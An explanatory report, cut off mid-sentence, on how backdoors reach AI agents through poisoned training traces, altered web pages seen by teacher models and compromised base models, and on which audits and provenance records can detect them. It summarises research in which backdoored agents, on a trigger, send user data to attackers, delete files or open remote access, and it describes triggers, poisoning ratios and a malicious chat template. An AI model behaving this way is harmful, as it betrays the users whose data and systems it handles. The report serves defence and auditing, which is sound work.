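# Backdoors that reach AI agents through web-collected training data and compromised base models

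## How web agents are trained, and what a backdoor in one is

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by operating a web browser, running commands on a computer or calling another program through its interface (an API). *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent from a plain language model by the loop it runs in. The agent chooses an action, carries it out, reads the result and chooses again until it finishes the task, whereas a plain model answers a query in one pass.

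A backdoor in an agent is a learned behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, which is some text or a pattern. The agent works normally until it encounters the trigger, then takes an action that an attacker chose in advance, such as sending the user's personal details to an outside server. Researchers have studied backdoors in machine learning since 2017, mostly assuming that the attacker supplies the training data or trains the model. The problem is wider for agents because much of their training data comes from web pages that nobody on the development team wrote. A developer can therefore end up with a backdoored agent even though no outsider has directly altered the dataset.

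### From base model to agent

To build an agent, most developers start with a base model, an existing model that they usually download from a public repository such as Hugging Face. It may already have had general training in following instructions. Small base models can be very bad at agent tasks before further training. For example, the robotics project *CaPtain* (2026) started with a four-billion-parameter model that scored 0% in the project's own environment.

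The developer then gathers traces. A trace is a recorded sequence of what an agent saw and what it did, stored as pairs of observations and actions, $(o_1, a_1), \ldots, (o_T, a_T)$. Here is an invented one for the task "order a desk lamp for under $30":

| Step | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shop home page; element 12 is a search box | Type "desk lamp" into element 12 and press Enter |
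| 2 | Results; element 31 is a lamp at $42, element 32 a lamp at $27 | Click element 32 |
| 3 | Product page, lamp in stock; element 47 is "Add to basket" | Click element 47 |
| 4 | Basket with one lamp, $27; element 52 is "Place order" | Click element 52 |
| 5 | Confirmation page with an order number | Tell the user the order number and stop |

The shop wrote everything in the middle column. The developer controls none of it.

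People can record traces by hand, but that is expensive, so developers commonly have a stronger model, the teacher, attempt the tasks while software logs each step. A smaller, cheaper model, the student, then learns from the log. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes this as the dominant pattern. The amount of data varies widely. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an earlier web agent trained on 278,000 traces with its own agent, which needed only 412 successful traces from a 235-billion-parameter teacher before a further stage of training.

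The imitation step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the recorded actions become likely. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, give the usual loss, which in the notation of the trace above is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)\right]$$

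where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's action at step $i$, $o_i$ covers everything in the student's input at that step, and the average runs over the teacher's traces. If the student gives a 10% chance to clicking element 32 in step 2, that step adds 2.30 to the loss; at 90% it adds only 0.11. Nothing in the formula measures whether the action was wise or whom it served. A harmful action in the data lowers the loss, once learned, just as a helpful one does.

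Developers often apply this loss to the actions alone. The training recipe of *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for building agents, masks out every observation, so the student is not trained to reproduce page text. It still learns to choose its actions based on the page. A backdoor similarly ties an action to a condition in the input.

Many developers follow SFT with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent only for whether it completed the task. In a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the agent makes several attempts at the same task and the software compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

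$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose one of four attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The successful attempt gets a score of about 1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58, so training makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely. Every action in an attempt gets the same score, even if it contributed nothing to the result.

Vattikonda and colleagues sampled 1,370 training configurations and found that SFT followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone on two suites of web tasks. On the simpler suite, the combination matched the best result of pure SFT with 55% of the computation. Still, four of the thirteen web-agent training pipelines listed in *OpenWebRL* use SFT alone.

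### Two policies in one set of weights

The most direct study of backdoors in this process comes from a team at ServiceNow Research, the research arm of a business-software company, and three academic institutions in Quebec. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, start from the agent's policy, the rule that turns an observation $o$ into probabilities over possible actions. A successful backdoor splits that policy into two cases:

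$$\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t \in o \\ \pi^{\star}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is the trigger and $\theta'$ denotes the weights after fine-tuning. The agent normally follows the policy $\pi^{\star}$, which does what the user wants, but it follows the malicious policy $\pi^{\dagger}$ when the trigger appears anywhere in the observation.

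Both policies carry the same subscript because they share the same weights. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early paper on backdoors in image classifiers, illustrates this with two networks side by side. One does the ordinary job, the other detects the trigger, and a final layer lets the second override the first. An attacker who cannot change the network's design has to find weights that make a single network do both jobs. That network has no extra component that an inspector could find and remove.

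Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, distinguish triggers in the user's request from triggers in something the agent reads while carrying it out, such as a page of search results. In one of their shopping examples, the agent buys a certain brand whenever it appears in the results, without checking whether another product would suit the customer better, so an ordinary shopping request can set off the backdoor. They also describe backdoors that corrupt only an intermediate step, for instance by always routing a translation through one particular tool. The final answer is still correct, so anyone who checks only that will miss the backdoor.

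Papers differ in what they call a backdoor. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) applies the word to triggers planted in an agent's planning, memory or tools, as well as to behaviours trained into its weights. The distinction matters because an operator can delete a poisoned memory entry, whereas a behaviour in the weights stays until further training changes it.

### Attack success, task success and false triggers

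Real agents fit the two-case formula only approximately, and researchers measure the fit with rates. Suppose an auditor who happens to know the trigger runs 200 shopping tasks twice, once on clean pages and once with the trigger on a page that the agent will read:

| | Clean pages | Pages with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completes the task | 90 of 200 | 88 of 200 |
| Agent takes the attacker's action | 2 of 200 | 190 of 200 |

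The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the agent performs the attacker's action, here 190 of 200, or 95%. The false trigger rate is the share of clean tests in which the agent performs that action, here 1%. The task success rate is the share of tasks the agent completes correctly, here 45% on clean pages and 44% with the trigger.

The attack success rate and the task success rate on triggered pages add up to more than 100% because an agent can carry out the attack and complete the user's task in the same run. In at least 78 of the 200 triggered runs, this agent did what the attacker wanted and still bought the right lamp. Boisvert and colleagues call an attack stealthy when both rates are high.

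An auditor who does not know the trigger can see only the left-hand column, which shows an ordinary agent with two odd runs. Often there would be no odd runs. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) installed a range of backdoors in an eight-billion-parameter model, and these backdoors had attack success rates of about 100% and false trigger rates of 0%. Attack success rates from different papers may not be comparable, because each team decides what counts as the attacker's action. Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack only if the agent used the malicious tool with the attacker's web address.

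### Backdoors and prompt injections

A prompt injection is instructions hidden in content that an agent reads, which the agent follows as if they came from its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) demonstrated the indirect form against applications built on language models, in one case by placing the instructions in the middle of a Wikipedia article. Because the attack works through the input, the model behaves normally on its next task once the text is removed.

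With a backdoor, the attacker's instruction is already in the model's weights. The trigger can be a harmless-looking phrase that contains no command, so a filter that searches web pages for suspicious instructions may miss it. Every copy of the weights carries the behaviour, whichever company deploys it.

The two attacks can combine during training. If an injection causes a teacher model to take a harmful action while it is recording traces, the log contains that action next to the text that prompted it, and a student model trained on the log can learn to associate the two. Boisvert and colleagues regard this persistence through training as the key difference from a one-off injection.

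### From street signs to agents

Backdoors are older than language-model agents. In 2017 Gu and colleagues trained a classifier for American street signs that mistook stop signs for speed limits whenever a particular sticker was on them, but lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images. After retraining for Swedish signs, the network still lost 25% of its accuracy on average when the trigger was present, and Gu and colleagues warned users about models from online repositories. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, needed only about 50 poisoned images in a training set of some 600,000 to achieve an attack success rate above 90% against face recognition. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, poisoned pretrained language models so that the backdoor still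 worked after users had fine-tuned them for jobs such as spam detection. By 2024 the targets included agents, as in the work on shopping agents by Yang, Bi and colleagues. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *BadAgent*, reported attack success rates of at least 85% on operating-system, web-navigation and shopping tasks, and no malicious actions on clean tests. Their main experiments assumed a powerful attacker who had poisoned half of the fine-tuning data.

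### Three ways in

The attackers in the 2024 work needed access to the training data or the training process. Boisvert and colleagues added an attacker with access to neither, so there are three places where a backdoor can enter an agent.

In direct poisoning, the attacker inserts malicious examples into the fine-tuning dataset, perhaps by posing as a data supplier. Most of a poisoned trace looks normal. In the lamp example, the product page in step 3 might contain an extra harmless-looking phrase, and the recorded agent would send the customer's address elsewhere before adding the lamp to the basket.

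Environment poisoning produces a similar trace without access to the dataset. The attacker only needs to alter some of the web pages or tool outputs that the teacher encounters while collecting traces. The developer's own software then saves the teacher's harmful action as a training example.

An attacker can publish the weights of a base model that already contains a backdoor. A developer who downloads them gets the harmful behaviour too, even if every trace in the developer's own dataset is clean. For the attack to work, the backdoor must survive the developer's fine-tuning, which it largely did in tests by Boisvert and colleagues.

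These attacks do not require inside knowledge of the victim's training run. Boisvert and colleagues assume the attacker knows the format of the agent's observations and the list of actions its software accepts, since an unsupported action would fail. Common agent frameworks publish both. Asking who supplied the dataset helps against direct poisoning, but it does little when the developer recorded the traces in-house on other people's web pages, and nothing when the backdoor is in the downloaded weights.

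### The two test suites

Much of the evidence on these attacks comes from *τ-bench* and WebArena. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) puts an agent in the role of a customer-service worker with database tools and a written company policy, while a second language model plays the customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and it scores each one by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking that the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

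*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests browsing with 812 tasks on working imitations of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a content-management system. Boisvert and colleagues used WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 tasks. *WebATLAS* (2025) explains that these tasks passed a quality check after many of the originals had proved impossible to complete.

Both suites are fairly simple by current standards. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a recent successor, reports that tau-Bench tasks require an average of 3.0 tool calls and cover two subject areas, while its own tasks require an average of 6.5 and cover ten. Results on the older suites are therefore less informative about agents that handle long and varied jobs.

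The scoring can miss a backdoor. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn full marks while breaking the rules, for example by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. An agent that copies the customer's address to an outside server and then processes the return correctly would earn full marks too.

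## Listing everything that shaped the agent, and what a dataset audit covers

A good test score does not rule out a backdoor, so an auditor also has to find out where the agent came from, starting with a list of every input that shaped its final weights. Boisvert and colleagues divide building an agent into acquiring a base model, curating data and fine-tuning. The list needs more detail than that, because data curation alone involves a teacher model, a set of websites and filtering software, and the developer may control only the software.

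### The inventory

For an agent that shops online, the inventory might look like this:

| Input | What the developer should record | Who could have altered it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name, version, publisher, file hashes and parent models | The publisher, or anyone able to replace the files |
| Base model's pretraining data | The publisher's description, or "unknown" | Anyone whose web pages the publisher collected |
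| Teacher | Name, version, dates of use and the instructions it received | The company that trained or hosts it |
| Collection environment | Every site and tool the teacher used, with dates and saved copies of their output | Site owners, tool operators and anyone who can post on the sites |
| Trace filters | The rules or judge models that chose which traces to keep | The developer, or the suppliers of the judge models |
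| Dataset | The source of each trace, all later edits and a hash of the final version | Data suppliers and anyone with write access |
| Training rewards | The tasks, and the code or model that scored each attempt | The developer, or the suppliers of the tasks and scoring tools |

The row for pretraining data will usually be the emptiest. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns from huge amounts of text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. To get that much, developers scrape data from a wide range of sources. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. NIST adds that attackers can also poison later stages, such as instruction tuning and training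 on human feedback, where many people contribute examples. A company that downloads the finished model inherits the effects of all this data but usually can't see it.

Every model on the list also has its own lineage. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which represents the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, recommends recording it, including any earlier models from which its makers fine-tuned or distilled the model. Developers will be unable to trace many of these lineages in full. If a version number or hash is missing, the group advises writing that the value is unknown, which is more useful to an auditor than a blank.

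Dates and saved copies matter because an attack can start long before it has any effect. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, observes that malicious content may be inserted and activated at different times and in different components. An attacker could alter a product page for the week a teacher is recording traces and then restore it. An auditor who visited the page six months later would find nothing wrong, but a saved copy would still contain the alteration.

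The list should include rewards because they determine which behaviour later training can correct. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with a reward of 1 for resolving a software issue, partial credit for an unsuccessful patch that resembled the reference solution, and 0 for no patch. Like the scoring of *τ-bench*, this scheme does not penalise a theft committed during the task. An attacker who could tamper with the scoring would have another way to plant a backdoor, and Boisvert and colleagues cite earlier research on corrupted rewards.

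### Agents built on other companies' models

Some commercial agents are built on weights from other developers. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2, which the coding-software company Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor put Kimi K2.5 through continued pretraining, a short phase of SFT and large-scale reinforcement learning on agent tasks. They also cite *WebRL*, a research project that turned Meta's Llama models into web agents through SFT on human demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning. In both cases the developers controlled the later training but not the original weights. Zhan and colleagues do not suggest that either base model has a backdoor.

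The phrase "the dataset" can mislead when applied to a model like Composer 2. An auditor would have at least three collections to examine: the text for continued pretraining, the examples for SFT and the tasks for reinforcement learning. Even complete access to all three would leave out the data Moonshot used to train the base model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor could describe its own data first-hand, but it would have to rely on Moonshot's account of the earlier stages.

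Many developers can share one base model. Boisvert and colleagues warn that, because AI supply chains are so concentrated, a single compromised model or data-collection pipeline could spread a backdoor to thousands of deployed systems. Even if each developer carefully audited its own dataset, none of the audits would examine the base model they share.

### Why a clean dataset does not clear the base model

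Leaving aside the randomness in training, the final weights $\theta'$ are a function of the starting weights $\theta_0$, the dataset $D$ and, if the developer uses reinforcement learning, the rewards $R$:

$$\theta' = F(\theta_0, D, R)$$

A dataset audit examines only the fine-tuning dataset $D$. Suppose two developers fine-tune on the same clean dataset, one starting from a sound base model and the other from a backdoored one. Any audit of the dataset must reach the same verdict for both because the files are identical, yet the second agent may still have the backdoor. More time or better software would not help the audit find it, because the backdoor came from the base model, which the audit does not examine.

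One might hope that training on good examples would overwrite the bad behaviour anyway. The SFT loss gives no assurance of this, because it measures the model only on observations in the dataset. Let $\theta_a$ be the weights of a clean model and $\theta_b$ those of a backdoored one. If

$$\pi_{\theta_a}(a_i \mid o_i) = \pi_{\theta_b}(a_i \mid o_i) \quad \text{for every } (o_i, a_i) \in D,$$

then the two models have the same loss on $D$, however differently they behave elsewhere. A clean dataset will normally not contain the attacker's trigger, so what the model does when it sees the trigger adds nothing to the loss. Training may still weaken the backdoor as a side effect, because the harmful and ordinary behaviour share the same weights. Zhan and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning did weaken inherited backdoors in coding agents, but did not eliminate them.

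Further training also may not overwrite a backdoor, because developers choose training settings that preserve most of the abilities they downloaded the base model for, such as reading a page or planning a sequence of steps. Those settings give them no obvious way to keep everything useful while erasing one unwanted habit that never appears during training.

A developer who starts from random weights and audits all the training data has no inherited backdoor to worry about. But the audit would have to include the pretraining data, which may run to trillions of tokens. Most agent developers start from an existing model to avoid pretraining, so they need a separate reason to trust the weights they download.

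### A trusted author and a poisoned trace

With environment poisoning, by contrast, the harmful examples are in the dataset, but an audit can still miss them if it focuses on who wrote the data.

A developer might record shopping traces in-house, using a reputable teacher. A seller's hidden instructions on a product page could cause the teacher to send the customer's address to an outside server before completing the order. Because the order went through, a filter that looks for completed tasks would let the trace into the dataset, just as it does thousands of good ones.

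An auditor now checks the dataset's records. The edit history has one entry, from the developer's own software. The file has not changed since then, so its hash matches. Nobody outside the company contributed to the dataset, and the teacher's name and version are correct. The records are all accurate, but none of them identifies the seller, who changed a web page and never touched the dataset.

Quality filters may not catch poisoned traces either. In the web experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, one language model read a summary of what the teacher had done and assigned a goal to the trace. A second model then judged whether the trace made sense for that goal, and the pipeline kept only traces with high scores. Poisoned traces passed both stages. They could pass because the second model compared each trace with a goal written to fit it. Such a filter is meant to remove aimless or confused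 browsing, and it can give a high score to a purposeful trace with one harmful step.

Auditors who read the traces themselves are in a better position, because the traces contain both the harmful action and the instructions that prompted it. They still have to judge which actions are harmful, and this is difficult. A shopping agent has legitimate reasons to send an address to a courier or a payment service, so the same type of action may be harmless in one trace and theft in another. The guardrail models that Boisvert and colleagues tried usually missed the poisoned examples. The researchers attribute this partly to the fact that these models tend to examine inputs and outputs in isolation, when the harm depends on the user's goal and the earlier steps.

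### What each check could see

The table below compares the attack routes against five common checks. "Yes" means the material the check covers contains some evidence of the attack. "No" means the check cannot reveal the attack, even when done well.

| How the backdoor enters | Hash or signature of the base model | Edit history of the dataset | Reading the SFT traces | Tests of the base model | Tests of the finished agent |
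|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the base model's files after release | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The publisher releases a base model that already has a backdoor | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone adds malicious traces to the developer's dataset | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A data supplier delivers malicious traces | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| An altered page or tool misleads the teacher | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
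| Someone corrupts the training rewards | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The second row applies whether the publisher installed the backdoor deliberately or picked it up from poisoned pretraining data. In the fourth row, the edit history begins on the day the data arrived, so it can't reveal that a trace was already malicious on delivery. It can still identify the supplier, which is useful once someone suspects a problem.

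Only tests of the finished agent have a "Yes" in every row, because every one of these attacks is meant to change what that agent does. The other checks are still worth doing, because tests of either model may never activate the backdoor if the tester doesn't know the trigger. Reading the traces or verifying a hash doesn't require knowing the trigger, although someone who knew it could search the traces faster.

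A "Yes" also doesn't show how well a check works in practice, and there is little evidence on this for agent security in general. Truong-Le and colleagues collected 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack, and found that researchers had directly assessed only 278 of them. Their review covers prompt injection, malicious tools and other attacks as well as backdoors, so these figures are not specific to backdoors.

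### What provenance records prove

Provenance records show where a model or dataset came from and whether it has changed since. The simplest is a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. A SHA-256 hash, a common type, is 64 characters long, and changing even one of a model's weights will almost certainly change the hash. The publisher posts the hash, and the developer computes it again after downloading the file. A match shows that the developer's copy is identical to the publisher's.

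A posted hash is of little use if an impostor posted it along with a false file. Model signing addresses this by adding a digital signature. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the corresponding public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file.

Neither method provides information about behaviour. If the publisher installs a backdoor before computing the hash, the hash will match and the signature will be valid. New Zealand's NCSC, in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, cautions that such methods verify data only against the source and do not cover changes made before publication. The same limit applies to NIST's recommended defence for datasets made up of web addresses, in which the provider publishes hashes of the pages. Developers can then detect a page that someone has replaced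 since, but a page that was already malicious when the provider hashed it will pass.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the finished agent has a new hash that doesn't show which base model it came from. The developer has to record both models' hashes and note that the agent came from the base model. New Zealand's NCSC recommends that organisations keep a registry of the specific versions they have verified, tested and approved.

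Some model file formats can contain executable code that runs when a user loads the model. Scanning the files for malware protects the developer's computers, as does using formats that store only weights, which New Zealand's NCSC recommends. But a malware scan can't find a backdoor of the kind discussed here, because the backdoor consists of ordinary weights and contains no malicious code. NIST says that vulnerability scanning can help with some supply-chain risks, but that poisoned models require new methods, such as research techniques that look for backdoors in a model's internal workings.

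The usual record for a dataset is a datasheet, which describes how the data was collected, what it contains and what it is for. An accurate datasheet for the poisoned shopping traces would list a reputable teacher, well-known shopping sites, automatic quality filters and no outside contributors. That would reassure a reader who checked only who made the dataset. If the datasheet also listed the individual pages and their collection dates, an investigator could start with those.

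An AI bill of materials gathers such information into one structured file. The G7 group compares it to an ingredient list and published minimum elements for it in May 2026. These are to be used alongside the ordinary software list in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The AI elements include a model's lineage, training methods and hash, and a dataset's sources, collection methods and curation steps. For synthetic data, they also include the generation method, where a developer could name the teacher and the trace filters.

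The G7 group's entries cover crawled pages and training rewards less well than the rest of an agent's inventory. The group gives web crawling as an example of a collection method but does not specifically request a list of the pages, and it gives GRPO as an example of a training method without mentioning the rewards. It also considered an entry for a system's level of autonomy, which could help in judging the damage from a compromised agent, but decided against a separate one.

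The elements are voluntary, and the group says a bill of materials is insufficient unless organisations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on software bills of materials until July 2025, told Infosecurity Magazine that many of the groups of elements are hard to measure, or even to define in a way that works across organisations (*Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*).

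The clearest benefit of lineage records comes after a backdoor is discovered. If researchers find one in a popular base model, a company with good records can identify every agent it built from those weights and withdraw them the same day. Without the records, it may not know which of its agents are affected.

### What agencies and the law ask for

Official advice covers both datasets and base models, but it is more specific about establishing their origin than about detecting backdoors. In May 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published joint guidance that recommends digital signatures, provenance tracking and secure storage for data used in AI systems. In *New Best Practices Guide Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA encourages US federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to adopt those practices.

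The guidance from New Zealand's NCSC covers models in more detail. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) first published it in October 2025, with the US National Security Agency (NSA) among the partners. It explicitly describes model backdoors and recommends using reputable suppliers and bills of materials, testing outside data in isolation, and monitoring a model's inputs and outputs. For concerns specific to language models, it refers readers to the Top 10 list from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

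A developer could follow all of its advice and still have reason to suspect a backdoor in the base model. The document recommends testing a model's performance at the start and at intervals, but by its own definition a backdoored model performs normally until something activates the trigger. It also says fine-tuning can reduce some poisoning attacks, while NIST warns that backdoors can persist through fine-tuning and additional safety training.

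NIST recommends checking the integrity of downloads and filtering training data, but warns that poisoned examples may be very difficult to find in a large collection. It also suggests treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the harm from attacker-controlled outputs. This last measure does not depend on provenance records or on how the backdoor got in. For a shopping agent, it could mean blocking connections to unfamiliar servers.

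The EU's AI Act creates legal duties for only some AI systems. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training dataset and on "pre-trained components used in training". Those components plainly include a base model, so a clean dataset audit would not address everything the article names. It is less clear whether the paragraph covers environment poisoning, because the attacker manipulates the dataset only indirectly, through the pages a teacher reads. The paragraph does not prescribe a particular test for compromised base models or environment poisoning.

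These duties are not yet in force for most of the systems concerned. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028. Even then, the high-risk rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that buys desk lamps.

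## Choosing a base model: how a backdoor gets into one

A developer can record exactly which base model an agent started from and still not know whether that model has a backdoor. A malicious publisher might have fine-tuned a backdoor into an existing open model and released it under an attractive description. Or an outsider might have posted poisoned text on the web that an honest publisher later collected for pretraining, in which case even the publisher does not know about the backdoor. Researchers have shown that the first attack works very well, although the malicious uploads described below mostly carried ordinary malware. Poisoning the pretraining data takes much more effort, and the evidence on how much more is recent and partly conflicting.

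### A publisher who fine-tunes a backdoor into a model

A malicious publisher controls the data and method of the last training run and can test the result before releasing it. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, studied what such a publisher could do to coding agents. They poisoned some of the traces they had from a larger model, then fine-tuned two small open models from the same family, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, on the traces. The trigger was in something the agent read while working, such as a file in the user's project. Depending on the version, the agent then deleted the user's working files, set up a leak of every command the user typed, or opened the computer to remote control.

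These attacks succeeded in 84% to 95% of triggered runs on five well-known open-source projects unlike the training tasks. The false trigger rate was zero for five of the six combinations of model and harmful action, and 5% for the sixth.

Success rates that high required one poisoned trace for every two in the clean set, or a quarter of all the training data once other clean examples are included. With half as many poisoned traces, success on the unfamiliar projects fell to between 33% and 63%. In a test of one harmful action, the success rate was zero with only one poisoned trace for every ten clean ones. Few outsiders could slip enough poisoned traces into someone else's dataset to reach the higher rates, but a publisher can choose any ratio. The hardware requirements are also modest, since each fine-tuning run in *Kerkoporta* needed only one data-centre graphics processor and the reinforcement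 learning needed four.

Users might avoid a backdoored model that performs worse on ordinary tasks. Fine-tuning cut the smaller model's score on a set of terminal tasks from 31.0% to 24.1%, but a short run of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks raised it to 35.6%, while the attack success rate rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%. Syros and colleagues conclude that a backdoored model can outperform the clean one, which would give victims a reason to adopt it. The smaller model did so on the terminal tasks, but on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software repairs, both models remained below their clean versions, the larger one by seven points.

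The publisher doesn't need to know which software the victim will use to run the agent. Models that learned the backdoor from traces recorded in Claude Code also carried out the attack in two other coding programs, Pi and Codex CLI, without adjustment. The smaller model's average success rate was 97% in Claude Code, 74% in Pi, and 37% in Codex CLI, while the larger model's was 91%, 77%, and 63%.

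*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes a backdoor in a model that its publisher offers as a specialist assistant, such as one for live-streamers or people caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease. The trigger is a word or combination of words that those users would normally type. When a question contains it, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user, sends this to the attacker's server in what looks like a search request, and answers the question. In three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, the attack succeeded in more than 94% of triggered tests in every configuration, and scores on a general chat test fell by less than 1%. The attack only works if the agent has a memory of the user and access to the open internet.

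Zhang and Pei report false trigger rates of at most 1.2% on 5,000 general questions. Such questions rarely contain the specialist vocabulary that triggers the backdoor, but the intended victims use it constantly and would trigger the backdoor in ordinary use. An auditor who asked a specialist model its profession's everyday questions, and watched its tool calls as well as its answers, would have a fair chance of triggering the backdoor by accident.

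### What malicious uploads have contained

Attackers already use model repositories to reach victims, though in the following case the harmful part was a script rather than the model's weights. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an impostor had copied its description into a similarly named repository and added a script that installed data-stealing malware on Windows computers. Fadilpašić reports in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the fake reached 244,000 downloads and briefly topped Hugging Face's rankings before its removal.

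Another attacker uploaded malicious repositories that did not all contain a model. The company Pluto Security found 31 of them posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). The most popular had 28,412 downloads and contained only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. The script ran if the user had enabled an option that lets a model's own code run. The researchers cautioned that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers.

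A case from November 2026 came closer to a backdoor. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. One attacker had hidden a Windows program at the end of the model file, in a part that the loading software never reads. Another had altered the chat template, a small program stored with a model that arranges each conversation into the text the model reads. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added an instruction, not visible in the chat window, for the agent to download and run a script. Hugging Face has since disabled all five models, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another distribution service, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*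 (Faisal, 2026).

The altered template would look just like a backdoor to a user, but the harmful instruction is in a readable file, and replacing the template removes it. Düzgün's clean-up tool does this without changing the weights. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model may well keep its template, so it is worth comparing the template with the original publisher's and adding it to the inventory.

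The scan looked for altered templates and hidden data, so it does not show how many public models have backdoors in their weights.

A model can also perform worse when a prompt contains certain words, even if nobody has attacked it. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on coding tasks. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no politically sensitive words, according to a summary by HEAL Security. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*. CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. A passage quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* suggests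 that the increase was a side effect of training R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values.

If this were a backdoor, its attack success rate would be 27.2% and its false trigger rate 19%, whereas backdoors that researchers install often come close to 100% and 0%. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), CrowdStrike stressed that the effect is a long-term average. By a standard calculation, a tester would need about 400 prompts with the trigger and 400 without it for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The pattern also appeared in a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes the smaller model's biases as often more extreme. This matters to agent developers because a model trained on another model's output may pick up its unwanted associations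 even if nobody planted them.

### How much poisoned text pretraining needs

In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed two ways an attacker could get text into well-known training datasets. One is to buy expired domains that the datasets still list, a risk that NIST also describes. The other is to edit Wikipedia shortly before dataset makers copy it, so the copy keeps the malicious text even if volunteers soon revert the edit. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection of pretraining text, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026).

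An attacker would also need to know how much text to plant. Researchers had generally assumed that it was a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

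At every size 250 documents were enough, and 100 were not. To measure the effect, the researchers used perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. It rose by more than 200 after the trigger, when a rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share was

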